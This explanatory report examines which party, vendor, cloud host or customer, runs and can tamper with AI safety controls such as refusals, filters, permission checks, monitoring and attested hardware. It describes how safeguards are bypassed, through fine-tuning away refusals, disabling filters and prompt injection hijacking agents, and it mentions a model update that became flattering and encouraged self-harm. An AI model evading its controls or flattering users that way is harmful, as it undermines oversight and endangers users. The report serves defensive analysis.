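# Vendor-side and customer-side enforcement of AI safety controls in enterprise deployment

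## Kinds of control, kinds of deployment and who runs them

When an organisation deploys an AI model, someone has to run the safety controls that make the system decline dangerous requests, limit which records it can open and which actions it can take, and detect misuse. The company that built the model can run these controls (vendor-side enforcement), or the organisation that uses it can (customer-side enforcement). Often a cloud company acts as an intermediary and runs some of them. Who should run each control depends partly on engineering, since not every party has access to every control, and partly on contract and law, since the parties do not always trust each other.

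The term "safety controls" covers mechanisms with little in common, so no single answer about who runs them fits every case. A bank knows which of its employees may approve a refund, which the company that made its AI model does not, but the bank probably has nobody on staff who can tell which chemistry questions lead towards a nerve agent. Running a control also involves several jobs, which different companies can do, and how the organisation obtained the model largely determines who can do each one.

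### The parties and the controls

The *vendor* develops a model and sells access to it or licenses it. The *customer* is the organisation that uses the model in its own business. EU law has roughly equivalent terms, "provider" and "deployer", and gives each different duties. The *host* administers the machines on which the model runs, and can be the vendor, a cloud company or the customer. The *user* is the person who types prompts into the model.

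A bank might use an AI agent, meaning a model connected to software that lets it act as well as talk. The agent answers account holders in the bank's app, reads their account records and issues refunds. Here the bank is the customer and the account holder is the user, although the bank would call the account holder its customer.

*Refusal logic* is whatever makes the system decline a request. Part of it is in the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The rest consists of filters, separate programs that inspect the model's inputs and outputs. If an account holder asks the bank's agent how to build a pipe bomb, refusal logic has to make the system decline.

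A *permission check* tests whether a given user or agent may read certain data or take a certain action. For example, the wording of "Show me the last ten transactions" is harmless, so whether the agent should comply depends on whose transactions they are.

*Monitoring* means analysing use, as it happens or afterwards, to detect misuse or misbehaviour. Suppose the agent pays three hundred refunds of £49 over one weekend, all to accounts less than a month old. Each refund could pass every check, and only somebody looking at the whole weekend would notice the pattern.

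Refusal logic and permission checks both need an *enforcement point*, a place in the system where the control takes effect and which a request or action must pass to proceed. Monitoring often has no enforcement point and instead produces an alert that a person or program must then act on.

### Five jobs inside one control

Most of the division of labour that network security uses for access control carries over to AI safety controls. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a reference design for "zero trust", an approach that grants nobody access merely because of where their machine is or who owns it. In that design, a policy engine decides whether to grant a request and logs the decision. A policy administrator then carries out the decision by sending commands to a policy enforcement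 point, which opens, monitors and closes the connection between the requester and the resource. The access rules are based on the organisation's own roles and needs, and separate systems collect logs and security events for later analysis. These are logical components, so one machine may do the work of several, and each can run on the organisation's premises or as a cloud service.

Several organisations can each run part of the same AI control, so it helps to ask separately who writes the policy, makes the decision, carries it out, holds the logs and acts on an alert. For example, a bank's risk department might write a rule that any refund above £200 needs human approval. A policy service that the bank rents from a cloud company checks each refund against the rule, and the bank's payment gateway releases or blocks the money. The cloud company stores the logs, and an outside security firm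 suspends the AI agent when it receives an alert.

Separating the jobs also shows which controls are only policies. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* states that its acceptable-use policy forbids customers to circumvent the safety filters in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant. Microsoft also operates those filters, so it has the technical means to enforce the rule. If a vendor put the same rule in a licence for a model on the bank's own server, only the bank could carry it out.

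Whoever administers the enforcement point has final control in practice. If a policy engine returns "deny" but the payment gateway does not act on that result, the refund still goes out.

### Five deployments

Which party administers what depends on how the customer gets the model.

| Deployment | Where the weights are | Who administers the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own API | With the vendor | Vendor |
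| Model served through a cloud company | With the vendor or the cloud company, depending on the product | Vendor or cloud company |
| Private cloud | In an environment the customer rents | Customer, on the cloud company's hardware |
| Licensed on-premises software | On the customer's premises, under licence | Usually the customer, with the vendor's support |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | With the customer, and anyone else who downloads them | Customer |

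An API (application programming interface) lets the customer's software send text to the model and get text back. With the vendor's own API, the bank holds only an access key.

Companies can buy a model through a cloud provider under several different arrangements. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares two ways that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells them through Amazon Web Services (AWS). In Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the systems that run the model and is the only company that processes the data. In Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates those systems and processes prompts outside AWS, while AWS handles login, access control and billing. A bank could buy either product through the same AWS account, but its host would be AWS for Bedrock and Anthropic for Claude Platform on AWS.

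Anthropic runs the service offered through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, under both hosting options, one on Azure machines and the other on Anthropic's own. With Azure hosting, the records of a single filter can end up on both companies' infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, content that Anthropic's safety systems flag for review stays in storage on Azure, while the scores from its safety classifiers go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure.

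In a private cloud, the customer rents machines and runs the vendor's software on them. Mistral AI, a French vendor, sells this as "your cloud, our stack". Cohere, a Canadian vendor, leaves the deployment infrastructure to the customer but provides guidance and support, according to its *Private deployment overview*. It offers the same arrangement on the customer's own hardware. Cohere promises in *Private deployments* that it has "zero access" to the data its customers process. This is attractive for privacy, but it also means that Cohere cannot monitor those deployments for misuse, so they are monitored only if the customer does it.

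On-premises software can also run "air-gapped", with no outside connection. Google has made its Gemini models available in this form, and SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names several Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early adopters. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes the air-gapped product as Google-engineered hardware and software that operates entirely inside the customer's perimeter. It is less clear in this case whether the customer "holds the weights", because the file is in the customer's building but the vendor may have locked it inside hardware that the customer cannot easily open. The vendor may rely on remote attestation (cryptographic evidence of which software a distant machine is running) to check that the lock is still intact.

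Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama. A bank that hosts one is bound at most by a licence, and the vendor may not know that the bank is using the model. On rented machines, this arrangement can look the same as a private cloud because the customer administers the software in both. The difference is that a private-cloud customer's contract lets the vendor demand an audit or stop sending updates.

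### One refund request, step by step

An account holder writes to the bank's agent: the bank charged a £35 overdraft fee twice, and would it please return one of them. Suppose that the bank uses a vendor's API. A control could act at any of these points:

1. The bank's app verifies the login. This is a permission check, and the bank runs it.
2. A filter in the bank's application scans the message for abuse, or for prompt injection, which is text written to hijack the model's behaviour. AWS recommends such extra input filters as a way to identify problematic users and patterns early.
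3. The bank's software fetches the account record and adds it to the prompt. Whether this user may see this record has to be settled before the record goes in. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* gives the reason: foundation models "have no concept of access control" over the data in front of them. Anything in the prompt can come out in the answer.
4. The prompt reaches the host, which verifies the bank's credentials and may run an input filter of its own.
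5. The model processes the prompt. If its training disposes it to refuse, it refuses here.
6. The host may filter the output before sending it back.
7. The output contains a structured request to call the refund tool, with an account number and an amount. No money has moved. The bank's software compares the account with the login, looks up whether the fee really appears twice, and tests the amount against the limit.
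8. The payment system applies its own limits and records the transaction.
9. Copies of the exchange may now lie in the logs of the bank, the host and the vendor (unless the vendor has promised zero data retention, a commitment not to keep prompts or responses after processing). Any party with a copy can search it for signs of misuse.

Steps 4 to 6 run on the host's machines, so their location depends on the deployment. If the bank hosts an open-weight model itself, it takes over all three, and the vendor contributes only the tendency to refuse that was trained into the weights. Steps 1, 3, 7 and 8 stay with the bank in all five deployments because they depend on its accounts, staff and payment system, except that part of step 7 may move to the vendor's platform if the bank rents the agent as well as the model. Anthropic, for example, sells "managed agents" whose sessions and stored credentials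 can sit on its platform.

AWS engineers consider step 7 very important. On its security blog, AWS recommends that fixed, fully specified rules outside the agent govern which tools it can use and which data it can reach, because AWS reasons that manipulating the model cannot bypass them. This is true for actions the rules forbid, but a hijacked agent can still take any harmful action they allow, such as paying £35 to someone the bank owes nothing.

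The importance of each control also depends on how freely the agent acts. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four levels. An agent that proposes a refund and waits for an employee's approval has "prescribed agency". One that pays refunds by itself within preset limits has "supervised agency", for which AWS puts more emphasis on continuous monitoring and a working off switch. The bank could move its agent from prescribed to supervised agency by removing a single approval screen, and would then need monitoring to catch the problems the employee used to catch.

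### Who answers for what: the shared-responsibility tables

Cloud companies have long published tables that divide security duties between themselves and their customers. AWS summarises the division by saying that it handles security "of the cloud" and the customer handles security "in the cloud". Its *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* repeats this for AI. The tables usually have a column for each of three kinds of service. Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished application, such as Copilot. Platform as a service (PaaS) is a managed building block, such as a model behind an API. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is rented machines on which the customer runs any software it chooses. Several organisations have now extended these tables to AI.

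Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers, platform, application and usage, and puts a safety system at the first two. The platform's safety system filters harmful inputs and outputs. The application's safety system inspects what the application adds to the prompt and the traffic to plugins and data sources. In the refund example, the platform's safety system belongs at steps 4 and 6, and the application's at steps 2, 3 and 7.

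Manral's *Generative AI* (2023), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is an early proposal. The most detailed scheme is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project. CoSAI's contributors include Cisco, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, according to its *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026). The three schemes assign responsibility for safety filters as follows.

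| | Finished application (SaaS) | Platform (PaaS) | Rented machines (IaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft at the platform layer, customer in the application | Customer |
| Manral | Customer, for much of the prompt filtering | Provider supplies some guardrails, customer the rest | Customer |
| CoSAI | Provider | Provider supplies basic guardrails, customer secures the application | Customer |

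The three tables agree about rented machines and roughly about platforms. For finished applications, Manral assigns a large share of the filtering to the customer, while the other two assign it to the provider. Part of this difference may come from definitions, since Manral's "service user" is a company that builds applications for others, whereas Microsoft means an office that switches on Copilot. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in its answer, because it sells finished applications and advises organisations to begin with them on the grounds that they leave the customer the least to do. None of the three tables has a column for on-premises machines.

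CoSAI notes that AWS had published no shared-responsibility model for AI by May 2026. AWS's scoping matrix sorts projects into five classes by how much of the model the customer owns, from an employee using a public chatbot to a company training its own model, and lists the security concerns for each. Customers have to work out who is responsible for what from product documentation. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes the customer responsible for the model's inputs and outputs. AWS runs automated abuse detection and may suspend the access of a customer who breaks the terms or fails to answer its questions.

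CoSAI's framework also breaks duties down by component, and insists on exactly one *accountable* party for each, the one that answers for the result, while others may be *responsible* for doing the work. For content filtering the accountable party is the model provider, and the deploying organisation is responsible. For the application's safety systems it is the application developer. For identity and access management it is the deploying organisation, with the cloud company responsible for the underlying tools. In CoSAI's worked example, a prompt injection gets past a chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data. If that happened to the bank, the model provider would answer for the model's known susceptibility to such attacks, the cloud company for isolating its tenants from one another, and the application developer for the input checks and data access controls. The bank would answer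 for having classified its data and decided what the chatbot could reach. (The bank is quite likely the application developer too, in which case it answers twice.)

This is useful after an incident, when each company is inclined to blame another. But several table entries assign a job to a party that seems to lack the means to do it. CoSAI makes the model provider answerable for built-in guardrails even on raw infrastructure, where the customer runs the model on rented machines that the provider may be unable to access. Its content-filtering entry is also the same for all deployments. In Bedrock, though, AWS does not share retained prompts and outputs with the model's vendor, so a vendor answerable for filtering there cannot examine the traffic its filter missed. Manral assigns much of the prompt filtering to SaaS customers while observing that they cannot see the model or the data that ground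 its answers. Microsoft's rule of thumb, that duties generally rest with whoever performs the task, avoids such mismatches but leaves open who should perform it.

Two of the bodies have begun to ask for proof. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* is a catalogue of AI controls with separate auditing guidelines for each role. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that version 1.1 added 13 controls on model integrity, protection of weights and security of the running model. CoSAI lists the evidence that each party should produce, and leaves the penalties for failure to contracts and law. For the most autonomous agents, it wants the results of a kill-switch test every month or after each deployment. A passed test shows that the bank was able to stop its refund agent on that day. A host's guardrail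 configuration proves less, because an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can change it an hour after the host submits it as evidence.

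## Tamperability, or who can switch a control off

A control is tamperable by any person or organisation that can disable it, alter it or route work around it. An account holder chatting with a bank's refund agent cannot access the filter on the bank's server, but the bank's system administrator could quickly turn it off. Whether the filter is strong enough therefore depends on who might try to tamper with it.

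### Two tests from computer security

The classic test dates from 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and feared that one of them would write a program to get at files above their clearance. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed that every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program should pass through one mechanism, which compares the attempt with a list of what the user may do. Anderson called the idea a *reference monitor* and set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it:

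1. It is tamper-proof.
2. It is always invoked, so no request reaches the data by another path.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The first two depend on the third, since nobody can know that a mechanism has no gaps until they have examined all of it.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system did something on the program's behalf, such as reading a file, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine, and testers had already broken into it several times. When such tests fail to find a way in, Anderson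 wrote, all one can say is that the security of the system is unknown. Red-teaming, in which people attack an AI model to find its weaknesses, has the same limit.

A refund limit could pass all three requirements, because the code that compares an amount with £200 is only a few lines long. Refusals trained into a model's weights fail the third, verifiability, because there are billions of weights and nobody can list the inputs on which the model will comply. A separate filter is often a trained model too, smaller but no easier to verify. Refusal logic would therefore fail Anderson's test whether the vendor or the customer runs it, and moving it between them affects only the first two requirements. Monitoring usually blocks nothing, so it is not a reference monitor, but its logs still need protection from tampering.

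A second rule comes from software development. *CWE-602*, an entry in the catalogue of common software weaknesses kept by the American non-profit MITRE, describes a server that relies on the client, a program on somebody else's machine, to carry out a check that protects the server. In one example, the client verifies a user's password before it sends a command to change an address, and the server assumes that the password has been verified. An attacker who controls the client can remove the check. MITRE advises developers to repeat every client-side check on the server. It still sees some use in the client's check, which gives honest users quick feedback and helps to detect attacks, because input that the client should have rejected suggests that someone has altered the client.

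When this rule is applied to AI, the party that relies on a check for protection is in the server's position. For the refund limit, that party is the bank and the vendor's model is in the client's position, so the bank should check the amount itself even if it has instructed the model never to exceed the limit. A filter on questions about nerve agents protects the public, and the vendor has taken on that job. The bank's machines are then in the client's position, so the vendor should run the filter.

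Suppose a vendor wants its filter to apply to every request, including those from the customer's own staff. Whether the filter meets Anderson's first two requirements against the customer depends on the deployment.

| Deployment | Can the customer send requests around the filter? | Can the customer alter the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own API | No, if the vendor applies it to all traffic | No |
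| Model served through a cloud company | No, unless the host makes it optional | Only the settings that the host offers |
| Private cloud | Yes | Yes |
| Licensed on-premises software | Yes, unless the vendor has sealed the hardware | Yes, unless the vendor has sealed the hardware |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Yes | Yes |

### The argument for keeping controls away from the customer

Anderson took it for granted that somebody had locked the computer room. Physical security lay outside the reference monitor, which was reasonable when the Air Force owned the machine and the threat came from its users. When a company runs a vendor's model on its own premises, the party that the vendor may want to restrain owns the room. The argument for vendor-side enforcement starts from this difference:

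1. Whoever administers a machine can alter what runs on it.
2. Some safety controls exist to restrain the customer.
3. So those controls cannot rest on machines that the customer administers.

On ordinary hardware, the first premise is true almost by definition. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes filters around an open-weight model as valuable but trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. It also reports that people have fine-tuned (further trained) thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. The premise does not hold for some sealed devices. For example, a shop cannot change how the payment terminal on its counter handles card numbers, because the manufacturer sealed it. Vendors can try to seal AI models in a similar way, and the premise fails to the extent that they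 succeed.

The second premise is true of fewer controls than one might expect. A refund limit protects the bank by restraining the agent and the account holder, so the bank has no motive to disable it. The same is true of a filter against prompt injection. The controls that restrain the customer mostly prevent harm to outsiders, and they include refusals on weapons, bans on particular uses and the vendor's own monitoring for misuse. Most customers, such as a bank with no wish to make chemical weapons, cooperate with these controls too.

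Even a cooperative customer may employ thousands of people, and a single employee with an administrator's password, or an intruder who has stolen it, can switch the filter off. An employee might do so without malice. For example, if the filter keeps blocking the fraud team's questions about how scams work, an engineer might switch it off to clear the backlog and forget to switch it back on.

The word "cannot" in the conclusion is too strong, because a contract can deter tampering. A licence can forbid the customer to disable a filter, let the vendor send auditors and make the customer pay for a breach. These terms deter a customer that the vendor can identify and that has something to lose, such as a bank. They work less well if a breach leaves no trace, and an administrator who can disable a filter can often edit the logs that an auditor would read. They also work badly where money cannot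 repair the harm, as in a poisoning, whereas a bank can recover a wrongly paid refund or write it off.

With open-weight models the deterrent mostly disappears, since the vendor may not know who has a copy, and the vendor cannot withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that it had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot recall copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

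Despite these objections, a control should not depend only on ordinary machines that the customer administers if it has to hold against a customer willing to break the contract and its failure would do irreparable harm.

### Which controls hold against which adversary

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines this question for a larger set of controls, covering twenty mechanisms for governing a model in use. Six monitor the model, seven verify claims about it (such as which model is running), and seven enforce limits. For fifteen of the twenty, a major vendor already has the underlying technology in production.

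Ansari then rates every mechanism as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable against four adversaries: the model's developer, its deployer, its user, and someone who fine-tunes it or builds software around it. Ansari considers each adversary at three levels of strength, the highest being a state or something comparable. The ratings for users and deployers differ sharply.

| Adversary | Adequate at low capability | At medium capability | At high capability |
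|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Deployer | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Seven enforcement mechanisms, including output filters and the off switch, are adequate against a weak deployer but not against a medium one. Only remote attestation and cryptographic signatures on the model's tool calls are adequate against both. A large bank with a competent IT department is probably a medium-capability deployer, so these failures concern ordinary enterprise customers as well as states.

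Against the state-level deployer Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms inadequate and three partial. The main reason is the first premise of the argument above. A state can run the model on its own machines, out of reach of the platform on which the filters, quotas and usage records depend. (Rate limits keep a partial rating, on the grounds that a deployer still has to cross the platform's boundary to reach commercial scale. This is hard to follow, since a state with enough machines of its own has no quota to exceed.)

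Fine-tuning matters because it can remove controls that are part of the model. Ansari separates three cases:

- Refusals trained into the weights are directly exposed, because fine-tuning changes the weights.
- Rules and sandboxes in the software around the model can survive, unless the person doing the fine-tuning also controls that software.
- A separate classifier, an account limit or a suspension by the platform survives unless that person controls the platform.

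If the bank fine-tunes a model through a vendor's service, only the first kind of control is at risk. If it fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own server, all three kinds are at risk, because the bank also runs the platform.

A customer can sometimes bypass a control that runs on the vendor's machines. Ansari finds that vendors offer output filters in very different forms. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers, AWS sells a configurable layer called Bedrock Guardrails, and OpenAI offers a free moderation service that the customer's software calls before or after the main request. The customer cannot alter the moderation service, because it runs on OpenAI's machines, but can choose not to call it. As a control on the customer, the service therefore fails Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked.

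Ansari's ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater, an engineer from outside the field, re-rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness, agreeing on five and differing by one step on two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is none, 1 is perfect), was 0.74 when near misses counted less than larger disagreements and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven items, one changed rating would have moved the weighted figure by about 0.13. Nobody re-rated the adversary matrix, the part most relevant to this section. The evidence on products comes from the documentation of four vendors, which Ansari searched by keyword and did not read in full.

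The exact counts are therefore not very reliable. The zero for state-level deployers is more credible than the others because it follows almost directly from the set-up, in which most of the mechanisms need a cooperative platform and this adversary has its own platform.

### Building the control into the weights

Vendors could avoid the problem if they could make a safeguard inseparable from the model. Researchers have tried to do this by training finished models to resist fine-tuning or to "unlearn" dangerous material. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attack these defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps, each a small update of the weights. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

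A more promising approach is to leave the dangerous knowledge out from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. (Parameters are the numbers in the weights, and tokens are words or fragments of words.) They trained one model on unfiltered text, and for the others they removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons.

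The filter had up to two stages. A keyword list flagged any document with at least two suspicious terms, and for some of the text, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The strictest version discarded everything the list flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this set, so they removed questions that a model could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model could not compare the options, on which the filtered models scored at chance level. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

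The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

Companies often fine-tune models on their own documents for good reasons. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning their models on harmless encyclopaedia text quickly undid the rival safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics. The filtered models became no more capable on those topics than before. A bank that fine-tuned a model on its own paperwork could therefore undo circuit breaking without knowing it, but not filtering.

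In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a harmless article with one sentence on the filtered topic could stay in the training data. Their models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would after training with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30.

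Restoring the lost ability to the filtered model took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as restoring it to a model treated with a leading unlearning method. The filtered model was also easier to train to decline medical questions, although one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise what it should refuse.

Both methods depend on finding the dangerous text among billions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that tolerates labelling mistakes better. It confines the unwanted knowledge to particular parameters during training, so the developer can remove those parameters afterwards.

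It is still unclear how much this helps a vendor that wants to release its weights. The 10,000-step figure comes from attacks run by the defence's own developers, and earlier defences looked much weaker once outsiders tested them. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though suitable training text may be harder to get. They also report that filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Nobody has shown that it can separate harmful knowledge from closely related useful knowledge, most obviously in computer hacking, where defenders need to know what attackers know.

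Filtering also stops working once somebody supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer dangerous questions when the relevant passage was in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood supplied information and fine-tuning together. The researchers see an advantage in this weakness for a vendor that keeps its weights private, which could train a filtered model and attach a database of sensitive material only for customers it trusts, such as a vaccine laboratory. The control would then be a permission check on the database, and the vendor could revoke a customer's access.

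Filtering the training data is a vendor-side control that goes with the model onto the customer's machine and needs no enforcement point there. But it affects all users alike, so it withholds the same knowledge from a vaccine laboratory as from a poisoner.

### Sealing a control inside the customer's machine

The other way to keep a control in force on the customer's premises is to prevent the customer from altering the software that enforces it. *Confidential computing* does this by running software in a part of the processor that the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrator, cannot read or alter. Cloud companies usually sell it to customers who do not want the host to see their data. When a licensed model runs on the customer's premises, the customer is the host and the vendor needs the protection.

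*Remote attestation* lets the vendor check from a distance that the locked area contains the right software. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. **Packaging.** The vendor encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the bank together with the program that runs the model and the filter. The vendor keeps the decryption key.
2. **Measurement.** When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint, and changing a single character of the software produces a different one.
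3. **Signature.** The vendor sends a fresh random number. The processor signs this number and the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built in and that never leaves the chip.
4. **Verification.** The vendor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, which shows that a genuine chip produced it. The random number shows that the answer is new and not a recording of an old one. The vendor then compares the fingerprint with those of the versions it has approved.
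5. **Key release.** If everything matches, the vendor sends the decryption key in a form that only the locked area can read. The weights are readable there and nowhere else.

If the bank's administrator removes the filter, the fingerprint changes, so the vendor withholds the key and the weights stay encrypted. The bank can still turn the machine off, but it can no longer run the model without the filter.

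Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it works well, so a filter that misses half of all dangerous requests will still pass. It also covers only what the hardware measured, so the vendor has to include the filter's settings in the measurement. Otherwise the administrator can change them without changing the fingerprint. Attestation does not cover what happens outside the locked area. The bank chooses which documents go into the prompt and what its software does with the answer, and it can run an unfiltered open-weight model on another machine.

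Attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys and on the chip's resistance to tampering by a customer who has physical access to it for years. Ansari rates attestation as only partially effective against a state-level deployer. One reason is that a state might compromise the infrastructure that issues or checks the keys.

This arrangement requires specialised hardware, and encrypting data between processors slows the system by an amount that depends on the workload. The vendor must run a verification service and keep its list of approved fingerprints current. Any patch to the measured software, even an urgent security fix, changes the fingerprint, so the vendor must approve the new version before the model can start again. If the verification service is down when the bank restarts its machines, the bank cannot run the model. The bank must also let a program it cannot inspect run on its premises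 and read its account records.

Casper and colleagues doubt that locking a model to secure hardware would be useful for safety outside niche applications, because the hardware requirement is a serious barrier and the open-weight ecosystem keeps changing. They are concerned with models that almost anyone might run. Licensing a model to one bank, for a few dozen machines whose serial numbers the vendor knows, is such a niche application, so the objection is much weaker in that case.

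The components needed for attestation are already on sale. According to Ansari, Google sells virtual machines with confidential computing, and NVIDIA documents the feature for two generations of its AI processors. But as of May 2026, none of the four vendors that Ansari examined offered attestation through its model API, so an API customer cannot verify which model or filter the vendor is running. Anderson raised the equivalent worry in 1972 about manufacturers that maintained the Air Force's operating systems, because nobody could guarantee that they had not left a "trap door" in the software. The first premise of the argument applies to vendors too, and attestation could let customers check on vendors as easily as it could let vendors check on customers.

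### Updating a filter behind an air gap

An air gap protects the customer from the vendor because the sealed software cannot send the bank's records anywhere, whatever else it does with them. But the air gap also prevents remote attestation, since the vendor cannot send the random number or receive the signed answer.

Google sells Gemini for on-premises use in air-gapped and connected versions. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that the air-gapped version became generally available in August 2025, while the connected version was still in preview. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, says the connected version runs on the customer's own hardware instead of Google's, and Google manages the software over its lifetime.

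The two products differ in which of Anderson's requirements they make easier to meet. With the connected version, Google can replace a weak filter remotely, but the customer owns the machine. With the air-gapped version, Google chooses and builds the machine, so it has more opportunity to make the hardware tamper-proof, but it has no remote access to it once it is installed. Google Cloud advertises NVIDIA's confidential computing as part of its on-premises offer. Neither Sambi's announcement nor Google's marketing explains whether the hardware ties the weights to a particular filter, or how a new filter reaches an air-gapped site.

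Because of the air gap, somebody has to carry the update into the building on a disk or similar medium, and somebody with access to the machine has to install it. A digital signature can show that the file came from Google and that nobody changed it on the way. Hardware can also keep a version counter that only goes up, which stops anyone from reinstalling an older, weaker filter, but neither measure makes the customer install the update.

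The vendor therefore has to settle in advance how the machine will get its decryption key, and has roughly three choices:

- It can release the key once, at installation. This is simple, but the model will then run for as long as the hardware does, with whatever filter it has.
- It can put a sealed device on the site that performs the verification in the vendor's place. The device can check fingerprints at every start, but it knows only the approved versions that somebody last loaded onto it.
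- It can issue a key that expires, so that the customer has to bring in a new one every few months along with the current filter. This gives the vendor real leverage, at the price of a model that may stop working in the middle of an emergency.

A defence ministry would probably reject the third choice, and might ask for proof that the vendor had not secretly built it in. Anthropic has stated in its dispute with the Pentagon that it has no kill switch.

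Slow updates matter because refusal logic goes out of date. If someone discovers a kind of prompt that gets past the filters, the vendor can correct the filter on its own API within days, and every API customer gets the new version at once. An air-gapped customer gets it with the next delivery, if it accepts the delivery. The customer may have good reason to wait, because an organisation that has been through a security authorisation process will not install new software casually. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, for example, lists the services that the US defence department has provisionally authorised at Impact Level 6, which covers classified information up to Secret. The vendor also learns less about attacks at these sites. According to Sambi, Google's on-premises gateway logs every model call for auditing, but on an air-gapped system those logs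 stay with the customer, so Google will not see an attack there unless the customer reports it.

Governments and their armed forces are among the organisations most interested in air-gapped models. Ansari rates no mechanism adequate against highly capable deployers like these, and they would also have the machine in their own building. The vendor has most of its influence over such customers before delivery, when it decides whom to supply, what the contract permits and what to leave out of the training data.

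## Refusals and content filters

A bank's fraud team spends much of its time on work that looks criminal out of context. An analyst might ask a model how gangs persuade students to pass on stolen money, or ask it to write a convincing fake text message from the bank to test the bank's detection software. A fraudster would make the same requests, and whether either gets an answer depends on up to four layers of controls: refusals trained into the model, classifiers the vendor runs, filters the customer can configure, and filters the customer adds.

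### The four layers

*Trained refusals* are part of the model's weights, and even the vendor can find their limits only by testing. An API customer cannot switch them off, but it can sometimes change what the model refuses by including instructions that explain who the users are and what they do. Changing refusals reliably takes further training.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) shows the effect of the model's own refusals separately from that of the vendor's filters. OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with OpenAI's filters and 2.0% without. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further to refuse less, completed 95.0%. A customer that negotiated the removal of Sol's filters would have gained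 almost nothing on these requests, because the model still refused them. The test covers only high-risk security requests, so it does not show how many routine requests the filters block.

The customer learns little about the vendor's classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API's response to a blocked request may name a policy area, such as "cyber", "bio" or "general_harms". This label lets the customer distinguish a classifier's block from the model's own refusal, but the response includes no score or threshold. Anthropic sets the safeguards for each model and policy area, while the customer can decide what happens after a block. The customer's software can pass the blocked request to up to three other Claude models, typically less capable ones, and the response names the model that answered.

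*Configurable filters* run on the host's machines with settings that the customer chooses. The customer can't see the classifier behind the settings, and the host decides what range of settings to offer and whether the customer may turn the filter off.

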